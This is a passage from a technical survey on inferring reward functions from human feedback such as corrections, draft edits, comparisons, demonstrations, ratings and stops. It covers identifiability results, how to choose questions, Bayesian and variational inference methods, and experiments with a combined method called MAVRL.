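The timing of a correction is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald tested the assumption that people judge the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse until they step in. A model trained on this assumption predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the model trained on the 30 matching points. A model that combined both kinds of evidence did well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. It also inferred goals better than an adapted version of Korkmaz and Bıyık's intervention model,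 which uses only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait for a moment when they can safely recover the robot. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot, so they did not test whether better inference leads to fewer corrections.

### Edits to a language model's draft

When a user edits a language model's draft, the edited text is itself a trajectory, so the designer does not have to construct one by deforming the original. The rest of the text stays in place, so the designer also does not have to assume what the model would do after the change. It is still an open question whether to treat the edited text as the best text or only as better than the draft.

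Evidence from translation suggests that editors often improve a draft without making it as good as it could be. *StalePO* (2026) examines 24,220 passages that an older system translated from English into Hindi and people then edited. On a measure of how much rewriting separates two texts, the edited versions differed from the old system's drafts by an average of 0.426 and from a newer model's translations by 0.517. Editors "correct rather than retranslate", so the edited versions keep much of the draft's wording. Using them as references can rank a better system below a worse one, because a better translation that departs from the old draft scores lower.

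A draft can also affect the format of the user's correction. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a simulated user wants a summary about hot dogs in a style for young children, and the draft is in question-and-answer form. The user corrects the style but keeps the question-and-answer format, which they had not wanted. A model that copies the edit would learn this format as if the user had chosen it.

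Treating the edit as an improvement avoids some of this, because the model learns only from how the edited text differs from the original. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for translation, where ordinary comparisons are less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale. An editor doesn't have to judge between two unfamiliar texts, since they made one to improve on the other. The best results came from training the model first to imitate the edited texts and then on the pairs.

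The same idea can produce a separate reward model. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, expert edits of them, and quality scores for both versions. Their best model matched 74% of the judgments in a benchmark of writing quality, while general-purpose language models did little better than guessing. About a quarter of the benchmark came from the same collection of edited paragraphs, but those examples were held out of training. In a separate test, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point.

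### Three uses for one edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to learn from the same edit:

- Treat the edited text as a demonstration and imitate it with supervised fine-tuning.
- Treat the edited text as better than the draft and train on the pair, for example with DPO.
- Treat the amount of editing as a cost and train the model to produce drafts that need less of it.

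These methods also differ in how they treat an unedited draft. The first uses it as an example to imitate. In the second, it has no effect because the two texts in the pair are identical. The third assigns it a cost of zero.

To analyse the methods, Misra and colleagues assume a balance between edits in opposite directions:

P(user changes y into y′) / P(user changes y′ into y) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

Here π*(y) is the probability that the ideal model, π*, would write y. The assumption is that if the ideal model would write y′ three times as often as y, users who see y change it into y′ three times as often as users who see y′ change it into y. The pairs of drafts and edits then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the negative of the expected editing cost as the reward. The assumption allows users to make small changes, and even to make a text worse sometimes.

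A model trained to imitate users' edits can at best match responses that users have edited once. If every edit has at least a 20% chance of producing the ideal response, one round of editing removes at least 20% of the gap between the model's responses and the ideal ones, but up to 80% may remain, however many edits the model imitates. DPO does not have this limit, but it needs drafts and edits that cover the kinds of response the trained model might produce. Learning from how much users edit works best when a simple function can predict that amount.

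Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods on writing emails and summaries, with a language model playing the user. "Strong" users edited each draft to meet all of their hidden preferences, such as brevity or a professional greeting, while "weak" users edited for only some of them at a time. After training, all the models wrote for strong users. The table gives the average amount of editing the models' drafts needed, relative to length, so lower is better.

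| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edit | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

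On summaries, imitation helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. With partial edits, DPO did better than imitation on both tasks, but with thorough edits to summaries it did worse than no training. The DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition from the responses.

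Training on both signals at once gave by far the best summaries but barely improved emails when the edits were partial. The last method keeps the separately trained models and gradually favours the one whose drafts users edit least. It was not the best in any column, but it avoided the worst failures of imitation and DPO. The overall pattern was similar when a different language model simulated the user in the final test.

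The simulated users always tried to apply at least some of their preferences, but a busy person may send a mediocre email unedited because fixing it isn't worth the time. A model that learns from how much users edit would treat that draft as perfect.

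## What each type of feedback can and cannot determine

There is a good case for relying on comparisons alone, although someone has to choose which pairs to show. If people never make mistakes, a demonstration, a correction and a press of the off switch all amount to statements that one trajectory is at least as good as another, and a comparison can express any such statement directly. Comparisons also take little skill to give, and their likelihood has only two terms.

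In the rug example, comparisons among the short path (S), the corner (M) and the long way round (L) can't separate candidate A (reach the goal and spare the rug) from candidate C (spare the rug, goal irrelevant), because their scores differ by the same two points on all three paths. To separate them, a comparison must include halting (H). If a person with β = 1 has already preferred L to S and now prefers L to H, the probability of A rises from 0.468 to 0.608 and that of C falls to 0.345.

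### Feasible reward sets as regions

The scores in the rug example depend on two features: whether the trajectory reaches the goal, and how many steps it spends on the rug (two for S, one for M, none for L or H). The reward is w_goal times the first plus w_rug times the second. Candidate A has weights (2, −1) and C has (0, −1). Candidate B, which rewards speed, has (0, 1) because the faster routes here have more steps on the rug.

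If a faultless person prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the weights w must satisfy

w · [Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)] ≥ 0

where Φ(τ) lists the features of a trajectory. With two weights, this draws a straight line through the origin and keeps everything on one side. With more weights, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the part that remains is a half-space. Several answers together leave a wedge, which is the feasible reward set. Doubling all the weights never changes which trajectory is better, so the size of a wedge is the fraction of all directions it contains.

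The table shows what remains if A is the true reward function. It leaves out the comparison of S with H, which tie under A.

| Feedback | Constraints | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison of S with L | w_rug ≤ 0 | 1/2 |
| All comparisons among S, M and L | w_rug ≤ 0 | 1/2 |
| One demonstration of L | w_rug ≤ 0 and w_goal ≥ 0 | 1/4 |
| All comparisons, including those with H | w_rug ≤ 0 and w_goal ≥ −w_rug | 1/8 |

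The demonstration puts two different constraints on the reward function, because L must score higher than both the paths over the rug and halting. It doesn't rank M against H, since neither is the best trajectory. The robot needs that ranking if a chair blocks the long way. No number of perfect demonstrations in the original room will provide it, but a comparison of M with H will.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the robot's task. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure it by the largest loss that any reward function in the feasible set could imply. Suppose only A and C remain. If the long way is open, L is a best choice under both, so the robot can take it without loss. If the long way is blocked, clipping the corner loses a point under C and halting loses a point under A. Flipping a coin to choose between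 them limits the worst expected loss to half a point. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing whatever minimises this worst case, whereas most existing methods pick one feasible reward function and treat it as the true one.

### What unlimited data leaves undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions would produce exactly the same data even with unlimited human feedback. The reward r(s, a, s′) can depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state s and action a.

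One change that is often invisible is potential shaping, which replaces the reward with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor and h assigns any number to each state. The bonus for entering a state cancels against the charge for leaving it, so the return of a complete trajectory changes only by −h(start). Trajectories from the same start keep the same ranking and the same gaps between them.

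Redistribution moves reward between the random outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a robot sliding on a slippery floor crosses a rug nine times in ten and misses it once. Adding nine points for missing the rug and subtracting one for crossing it leaves the average reward for sliding unchanged.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Faultless demonstrations of every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
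| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping that shifts all starting states equally |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of any fragments of trajectories | None |
| Faultless comparisons of any fragments of trajectories | Multiplying by a positive constant and, in some environments, other changes that preserve order |

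The table leaves out rewards for transitions the robot can never make. Comparisons of complete trajectories leave undetermined only a constant added to the reward of every trajectory, which doesn't change how they rank. The two points that separate A from C in the rug example are not such a constant, because A adds them to the paths that reach the goal but not to halting.

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than faultless ones. A noisy person picks the better trajectory more often when the gap in reward is larger, so their choices can show the size of the gap as well as which trajectory is better. This works only if the person answers the same question many times and their mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. The designer must also know β, since doubling the reward and halving β gives the same probabilities.

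The size of the gaps between scores matters when outcomes are random. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for L, M and S give the same order as scores of 100, 1 and 0. Suppose the robot can either clip the corner (M) or slide, which leads to L one time in ten and to S otherwise. Sliding has an expected score of 0.2 on the first set of scores and 10 on the second, while clipping the corner scores 1 on both. Even error-free comparisons of the three paths can't determine which option the robot should choose, but asking the person to compare clipping the corner with sliding would.

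Skalse and colleagues find that most of these data sources are enough to find the best policy in the environment that produced them, though in some environments faultless comparisons of fragments are not. The data may not be enough in a new environment. On a drier floor where the robot misses the rug half the time, the redistribution above would raise the average value of sliding by four points. Demonstrations on the original floor cannot reveal this redistribution, but comparisons can, because a person can compare a slide that misses the rug with one that crosses it. The problem also disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

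Combining two sources of feedback reduces the ambiguity if each provides information that the other lacks. But in a single environment most sources lack similar information, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments.

### Rankings with five queries and with unlimited data

These results assume unlimited data, so they don't show which type of feedback to ask for when a person will answer only five questions. Larian and colleagues studied this on a small grid with two reward features and a person who made no mistakes. They drew queries at random and measured how much of the space of weights remained feasible.

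| Amount of feedback | Smallest set | Second | Third | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five queries of one type | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
| Unlimited queries of one type | Comparisons | Corrections | Demonstrations | Stops |

Each demonstration contrasts the best action with every alternative in all the states it visits, so even one left only a narrow range of possible reward functions. Each query of the other types added only one constraint. In a further test with budgets of 1 to 20 queries, comparisons nearly matched demonstrations at 15 to 20. Corrections and stops levelled off with much larger sets of reward functions still possible. The comparisons were between random pairs, so the test may understate how much well-chosen ones reveal. It also counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, regardless of the effort each takes.

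Larian and colleagues also offer proofs that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible reward functions than each of the other types. Their main step, which is sound, is that every constraint from a demonstration, correction or stop ranks two trajectories, so a complete set of comparisons already contains it. The proofs also need the true reward function to favour the first trajectory in each pair, but the printed definitions for corrections and stops omit this condition.

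The word "strictly" requires the appendix's extra assumption that at least one comparison provides a constraint that the other type of feedback does not imply. This is nearly the same as assuming the result. When the other type is demonstrations, a ranking of two trajectories that are not the best, such as M and H, can provide this constraint.

The assumption can fail for corrections. Larian and colleagues allow a correction to replace the robot's trajectory with any better one from the same start state. If there is only one start state, as in the rug example, unlimited corrections cover every pair that comparisons do, so the two feasible sets are identical. The appendix therefore lists at least two start states among the conditions for the strict result.

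The high ranking of corrections also depends on this broad definition. Jeon and colleagues use a narrower one, in which a corrected path must end where the original did. With that restriction, corrections to a path that reaches the goal in the rug example would leave half of all directions possible, compared with a quarter after one demonstration.

### When one environment is not enough

Some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback a person gives in one environment. Larian and colleagues prove this using the feature differences between all pairs of trajectories in environment 1. If environment 2 has a feature difference that is not a linear combination of these, there is a direction u in weight space that is perpendicular to every difference in environment 1 but not to every difference in environment 2. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes no ranking in environment 1,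 but a large enough multiple reverses the ranking of at least one pair of trajectories in environment 2.

If a room has no rug, every trajectory has zero steps on the rug, so no comparison, demonstration, correction or stop can reveal the weight on rug steps. A layout can also limit what feedback reveals in less obvious ways. Across 200 random layouts of a six-square grid, complete sets of optimal demonstrations left a thin wedge of possible weights in some layouts and a much larger region in others.

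Larian and colleagues designed a method that first chooses a few layouts, then chooses the feedback to give in them. At each step, it picks the layout or piece of feedback that adds the most new constraints. They compared it with random selection using the same number of queries. The test used two sets of 50 layouts, one of ordinary grids and one of grids with lava, with 10 layouts in each set held out of teaching.

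The measure was regret, the reward lost by following the learned reward function instead of the true one. On the held-out grids, the method had zero regret with every type of feedback, while random selection had substantially more. On the lava layouts, its regret was near zero. It needed the fewest layouts with demonstrations, an average of 4.3 for the grids and 5.5 for lava. With stops, it needed 12.0 lava layouts, and the appendix reports an average regret of 0.188 across all 50, compared with zero for the other types.

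The type of feedback mattered less than the choice of questions. With random selection on the lava layouts, stops did better than comparisons because they tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. But the method requires a teacher who already knows the true reward function. It shows that a small set of highly informative feedback exists, but doesn't show that a robot without this knowledge could find it.

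### Comparisons of responses from language models

Comparisons for language models usually show two responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the best model from such comparisons when only the preferred response is recorded. Suppose model 1 gives safer medical advice and model 2 writes better poems. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. They would answer every comparison identically even though they want different models.

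Comparisons are also limited by which pairs people see. Comparing two whole models would show which one people prefer, but Whitfill and Slocum note that someone might take weeks to decide between two chatbots. They instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected these values for more than 25,000 pairs. The workers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

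In a small test where people could also judge the models as a whole, training on the amounts people said they would pay selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for direct preference optimization (DPO) on ordinary comparisons. In full training, the two methods gave the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighting each pair by the amount people said they would pay widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The payments were hypothetical, so they may not match what people would actually pay.

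In principle, noisy comparisons can show how much better one response is, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the difference from how often people prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum object that the model would treat removing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice as equally large improvements, since people would almost always prefer the corrected response in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one judgment for each pair, so they can't show how often people would choose each response.

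Developers can also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that under certain assumptions this makes labels more accurate, because the compared responses differ more in quality on average. In its tests, such comparisons worked better mainly when responses to the same prompt were too similar. But *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that comparing across prompts makes sense only if people judge all prompts and responses on a single scale.

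Comparing a poem with medical advice wouldn't solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem either. Which model is best depends on how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which model is best, because the user chooses the prompt.

### Choosing the next question

A robot can choose questions according to how much it expects to learn from them. Jeon and colleagues propose using expected information gain:

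gain = Σ b(r) P(c | r, C) log₂ [P(c | r, C) / Σ b(r′) P(c | r′, C)]

Here b(r) is the current probability of reward function r, and C is the choice set for the question. The outer sum is over all reward functions r and answers c, and the inner sum is over all reward functions r′. The formula gives the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty, in bits. This reduction is largest when each reward function gives high probability to one answer, but that answer differs between reward functions.

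The table applies the formula to the rug example, assuming a faultless person and equal priors. In the second column of results, the person has demonstrated L, which rules out B and leaves A with probability two thirds and C with one third.

| Question | Gain before any feedback | Gain after a demonstration of L |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task | 1.13 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Compare S with L | 0.92 bits | 0 bits |
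| Compare M with H | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |

A demonstration is the best feedback to ask for first, though with β = 1 comparing S with L would be better, because it would give 0.43 bits and a demonstration only 0.37. After the demonstration, comparing M with H resolves all the remaining uncertainty, while a second demonstration would probably just show L again.

Jeon and colleagues also found, in simulation, that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning. They used eight 25-by-25 grids, four for learning and four for testing, and reward functions with three weights. They ran 10 rounds of questions and averaged the results across 50 true reward functions. Using both types of feedback led to lower regret than demonstrations alone, and took fewer rounds to get there than comparisons alone.

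In the experiment, the robot asked whichever question it expected to leave the smallest feasible set, rather than using the information-gain formula. The simulated person made no mistakes. The robot judged demonstrations by the average size of the remaining set but comparisons by its worst-case size. This favours demonstrations, so the experiment does not establish exactly when to switch between the two.

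Starting with demonstrations can also mislead the robot if the person overlooked something. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee but gives little thought to how close it gets to people. The robot may become confident in the wrong weight for that feature and waste its first few comparisons correcting the mistake.

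One method uses the demonstrations to identify which features the person taught well. It builds a prior that keeps what the robot learned about those features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain, which favours options that differ in the neglected features. It also tells the person which features to focus on. In simulation, this prior beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, the prior and these explanations each improved the learned reward. The method assumes that a person given an explanation ignores all other features, so it could misread the answers of someone who doesn't.

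### Time and effort

The best question also depends on how long it takes to answer. Before any feedback in the faultless rug example, a demonstration provides about 1.2 times as much information as a comparison, so if the demonstration takes more than 1.2 times as long, the comparison gives more information per minute. Jeon and colleagues note that a designer can add answering time to the formula, but their experiment counted only questions.

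In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, each comparison took just a few seconds. Merker and colleagues describe comparisons as low-effort because the robot generates the options and the person only has to pick one.

The time the robot takes to prepare a question matters too. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. Participants preferred a robot trained on demonstrations and comparisons to one trained on demonstrations alone, but did not rate the combined system significantly easier to use. One participant also found the comparison questions hard to understand.

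Asking people to explain their choice in a comparison can provide more information and take little extra time. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) found that asking people to describe only the features that mattered to them did not take significantly longer than a plain comparison, though the study was small and could have missed a modest difference. Asking about every feature took longer, and people found it more frustrating.

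## Inferring one reward function from several types at once

A robot that has watched a demonstration may also have a person's answers to comparison questions and a few approval labels. All of these are evidence about the same reward function, so the robot can use them in a single Bayesian update. In principle, the update only requires multiplying probabilities, but these are hard to compute, and most of the research concerns ways to approximate them.

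### Multiplying the likelihoods

Jeon and colleagues give a rule for combining n pieces of feedback, c₁ to cₙ, of any mixture of types:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π [ exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(c))) ]

Each piece of feedback keeps its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient. The rule assumes that the pieces are independent given the reward function, so someone who knew the reward function would learn nothing about one piece from the others. If a single distraction caused two mistakes, the rule would wrongly count them as independent evidence.

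Any feedback with a likelihood can contribute a factor to the product, even if it isn't modeled as a Boltzmann choice. An approval label judged against a threshold is one example. Suppose a person in the rug example prefers the long way round (L) to the short path (S), then demonstrates L, then approves of the robot taking L. With equal priors, β = 1 and an approval threshold of 1, the three likelihoods combine as follows.

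| Candidate reward function | Comparison | Demonstration | Approval | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the goal and spare the rug | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.393 | 0.802 |
| B: reach the goal fast | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| C: spare the rug, goal irrelevant | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.095 | 0.193 |

None of the three pieces of feedback raises the probability of A above 0.58 by itself. The comparison is strong evidence against B but doesn't distinguish A from C, while the demonstration and the approval both do. If a chair now blocks the long way, clipping the corner has an average reward of 0.61 under the posterior, so the robot has good reason to keep going. The order of the feedback doesn't matter, because the posterior after one piece is the prior for the next.

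If the person never makes mistakes, multiplying the likelihoods keeps only the reward functions that fit all the feedback. Jeon and colleagues used this version to teach a robot arm to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A designer first wrote a reward function that produced the right paths in two training layouts. Many other reward functions produced the same paths there, but some failed in two test layouts. The person then improved one of the robot's paths, which ruled out reward functions that gave up too much efficiency to stay near the table. After one more comparison, every remaining reward function produced the right path in all four layouts.

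### Why the posterior is expensive

Combining feedback types runs into the same two sums that make a single type hard to learn from, one over every option and one over every candidate reward function. If the weights of the reward function vary continuously, the second sum becomes an integral:

Z = ∫ P(feedback | r) P(r) dr

Treating a demonstration as a series of actions shortens the first sum, but the robot then needs Q-values, and to get them it must solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that training a neural network to estimate Q-values can take hours, and that older methods would have to repeat this thousands of times.

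Comparisons avoid this computation, since the robot only has to add up the rewards along two trajectories it already has. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses this to infer a posterior from comparisons without planning. Grades and threshold labels take equally little computation. Adding one demonstration to a thousand comparisons can therefore make the posterior much harder to compute.

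### Checking every candidate

If the reward function has only a few weights, a program can cover their possible values with a grid, compute the product of likelihoods at each point and divide each product by the sum of all of them. This gives the exact posterior over the grid points. Ghosal and colleagues did this with 1,000 points.

The robot has to plan separately for each candidate reward function and each environment. In their robot-arm study, Jeon and colleagues could only approximate this planning, because motion planners can't in general guarantee the best path. They computed several locally good paths for each candidate and treated the best of them as optimal.

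The number of candidates also grows exponentially with the number of weights. With ten values per weight, three weights give 1,000 candidates and ten give 10 billion. A neural network can have millions of weights, so checking every candidate is impossible.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the grid with a random walk through the space of reward functions. In the simplest version, each step proposes a reward function near the current one and multiplies its prior by its likelihood. The walk moves to the proposed function if this product is higher than the current function's, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the current one. Over time, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rescaling constant cancels in the ratio, so the program doesn't have to compute the integral.

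After the three pieces of feedback about the rug, a walk at A would accept a proposed move to C 24% of the time and a move to B less than 1% of the time. It would always accept a move back to A. In the long run, it would spend 80% of its time at A.

The planning problem remains, because each proposal has its own Q-values. PolicyWalk, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, solves a planning problem for each proposal. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and then finds the reward function that would produce them:

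r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average of [max Q(s′, a′)]

The average is over the possible next states s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount factor. With no discounting, if stepping left has a Q-value of 2 and the best action afterwards has a Q-value of 1.5, the reward for that step must be 0.5. This takes one line of arithmetic, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires planning the whole task.

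The table shows how long each method took on small grids to produce one effective sample, the equivalent of one independent draw from the posterior. Successive steps of a walk resemble each other, so one effective sample can take many steps. The middle method is PolicyWalk with proposals guided by the posterior's gradient, which ValueWalk also uses.

| Squares in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
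|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours, while a variational method took 1 to 5 minutes. But ValueWalk reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations.

### Variational inference

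Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into ordinary training. The designer picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts a member q of that family until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Nobody can measure that closeness directly without knowing the posterior, so training raises a substitute called the evidence lower bound:

average of log P(feedback | r) over q − KL(q ‖ prior)

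The first part is larger when q favors reward functions that explain the feedback. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence in the formula measures how far q is from the prior. The bound never exceeds the log-probability of the feedback, and the gap between them is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. The table applies the formula to the three pieces of feedback about the rug.

| Belief q | Average log-likelihood | KL from the prior | Lower bound |
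|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally likely | −3.1 | 0 | −3.1 |
| Certain of A | −0.9 | 1.1 | −2.0 |
| The true posterior | −1.2 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

Putting all the probability on A explains the feedback best but moves too far from the prior. The true posterior has the highest bound. In larger problems, the family may not contain the true posterior, so the method returns the closest member it can find.

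Chan and van der Schaar applied this approach to demonstrations. Their method, AVRIL, trains an encoder, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and variance of the reward. A second network estimates Q-values, from which AVRIL computes the likelihood of the demonstrations without separate planning. If the two networks were not connected, the Q-network would only copy the demonstrator and the encoder would stay at the prior. AVRIL therefore adds a consistency term, weighted by λ, that favours agreement between the encoder's distribution and the rewards implied by the Q-values.

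This shortcut uses a single Q-function, although each reward function in the posterior has its own. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call such joint training "theoretically suspect". In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on 100 random grids. They gave each method five demonstrations of up to five steps and checked how often its 90% intervals contained the true reward.

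| Method | Intervals containing the true reward |
|---|---|
| ValueWalk (MCMC) | 89% |
| QVIRL (variational, with uncertain Q-values) | 90% |
| AVRIL (variational, with a single Q-function) | 52% |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, even though the researchers had chosen λ to match ValueWalk's results as closely as possible on separate grids. AVRIL ties the reward to one set of Q-values, which leaves out the uncertainty about those values. Its results also depend heavily on λ. On a grid of nine squares, λ = 0.1 left the posterior almost identical to the prior, while λ = 0.5 made the method nearly certain of the reward in eight squares. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found a variational method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request, and used MCMC instead.

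QVIRL, the new method in the 2026 test, puts the bell curves on the Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from those curves. Bajgar and colleagues tested it only on demonstrations.

### MAVRL step by step

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, extends AVRIL to several feedback types. It keeps the encoder and the Q-network but replaces the single likelihood for demonstrations with one likelihood per type. It uses the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons, the action-based formula for demonstrations and the ordered logit model for ratings. For stops, the chance of an intervention rises as the robot's shortfall accumulates.

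Each round of training has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of each type of feedback.
2. Use the encoder to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reward for every state and action in those batches.
3. Draw a random reward for each one, R = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard bell curve. Writing the draw this way lets training adjust μ and σ.
4. Use the Q-network to estimate the Q-values of the same actions.
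5. Compute the log-likelihood of each batch. Comparisons and ratings use the sampled rewards, while demonstrations and stops use the Q-values.
6. Add the log-likelihoods to the two terms below and adjust both networks to raise the total.

The complete objective is

Σ average log-likelihood of each type − λ_KL KL(q ‖ prior) + λ_TD log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

The middle term keeps the encoder close to the prior, which is a standard normal distribution for every reward. The last term, the consistency term, measures how plausible the difference between successive Q-values is as a reward under the encoder.

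Here a′ is the next action in the recorded trajectory, which may not be the best one. In good demonstrations it usually is. But the grid trajectories that people compare in MAVRL's experiments come from a random policy. On those trajectories, the consistency term pulls the Q-values towards the return from continuing at random, while the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops assume the best possible behaviour.

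To add another feedback type, a designer only has to supply its likelihood. Baur and colleagues say corrections could be added this way, but they did not model them.

### Experiments with four feedback types

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three grid worlds and three standard control tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They simulated all the feedback with the same kinds of model that MAVRL uses to interpret it. In the main experiment, each task had a fixed amount of each type of feedback.

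| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each grid | 64 | 1 | 64 | 256 |
| CartPole and Acrobot | 256 | 4 | 256 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 256 | 32 | 256 | 256 |

They then trained a policy on the learned reward and measured its return under the true reward. A score of 0 corresponds to acting at random, and 100 to a policy trained on the true reward. Each score is an average over ten runs.

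The full mix did best or nearly best on four of the six tasks, all but Acrobot and LunarLander. On LunarLander, 32 demonstrations alone scored 115.7, better than the full mix, which added 768 other pieces of feedback to the same 32, and better than training on the true reward. In a plain-language conference summary of the work, Baur and colleagues say that combining types "reliably beat using any single type alone", but the LunarLander result contradicts this.

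Maps of the learned rewards on one grid show how the types can complement each other. Demonstrations determined the reward along the demonstrated path but left it uncertain across most of the grid. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that the robot just passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified the dangerous areas.

The full mix also recovered the reward function relatively well. Baur and colleagues measured this with the EPIC distance, which is 0 when two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, a positive scale or a constant. The mix had the lowest distance on two grids (0.481 and 0.520) and the second lowest on the third (0.383). These distances are well above 0, so a policy can perform almost perfectly in one environment even if the learned reward differs substantially from the true one.

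#### Equal budgets

In the main experiment, the model trained on the full mix had more feedback than a model trained on any single type. On the grids, it had 385 pieces, while a model trained only on comparisons had 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with the same total for every combination of types. They used 256 pieces for LunarLander and 64 for each of the other tasks, with an automatic search to choose how to divide the total between types.

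On the grids, using the whole budget for one informative feedback type often worked better than splitting it across several, and the best combinations were pairs. The full mix's advantage in the main experiment may therefore come partly from having more feedback. Baur and colleagues report that combinations matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks, though no combination scored above 115.7 on LunarLander. The budget counts a whole demonstration as one piece of feedback, the same as one comparison.

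#### Comparison with MCMC and averaging

MAVRL performed as well as MCMC or better on the grids, and took less than five seconds per run compared with around 155 for MCMC. On LunarLander, MCMC required too much computation to run, while MAVRL took 47 seconds to train a reward model. This comparison uses the returns of the resulting policies, so it doesn't show that MAVRL's uncertainty estimates are as accurate as those from MCMC. Like AVRIL, MAVRL uses a single Q-function, which made AVRIL overconfident, but Bajgar and colleagues did not test MAVRL.

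Those times also leave out the search for good training settings. In the equal-budget experiment, the search covered 125 to 200 settings, with 10 or 20 runs of each, for every task and combination of types. Baur and colleagues warn in their code release that individual runs may settle on different solutions when retrained on different hardware, although the averages should be similar.

A simpler way to combine types is to train a separate reward model on each and average the results. This scored 94.1, 54.9 and 47.3 on the three grids, while MAVRL with all four types scored 100.0, 100.0 and 95.3. On LunarLander, averaging scored only 59.9. Separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales, so one model can dominate the average just because its scale is larger.

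#### Changed environments

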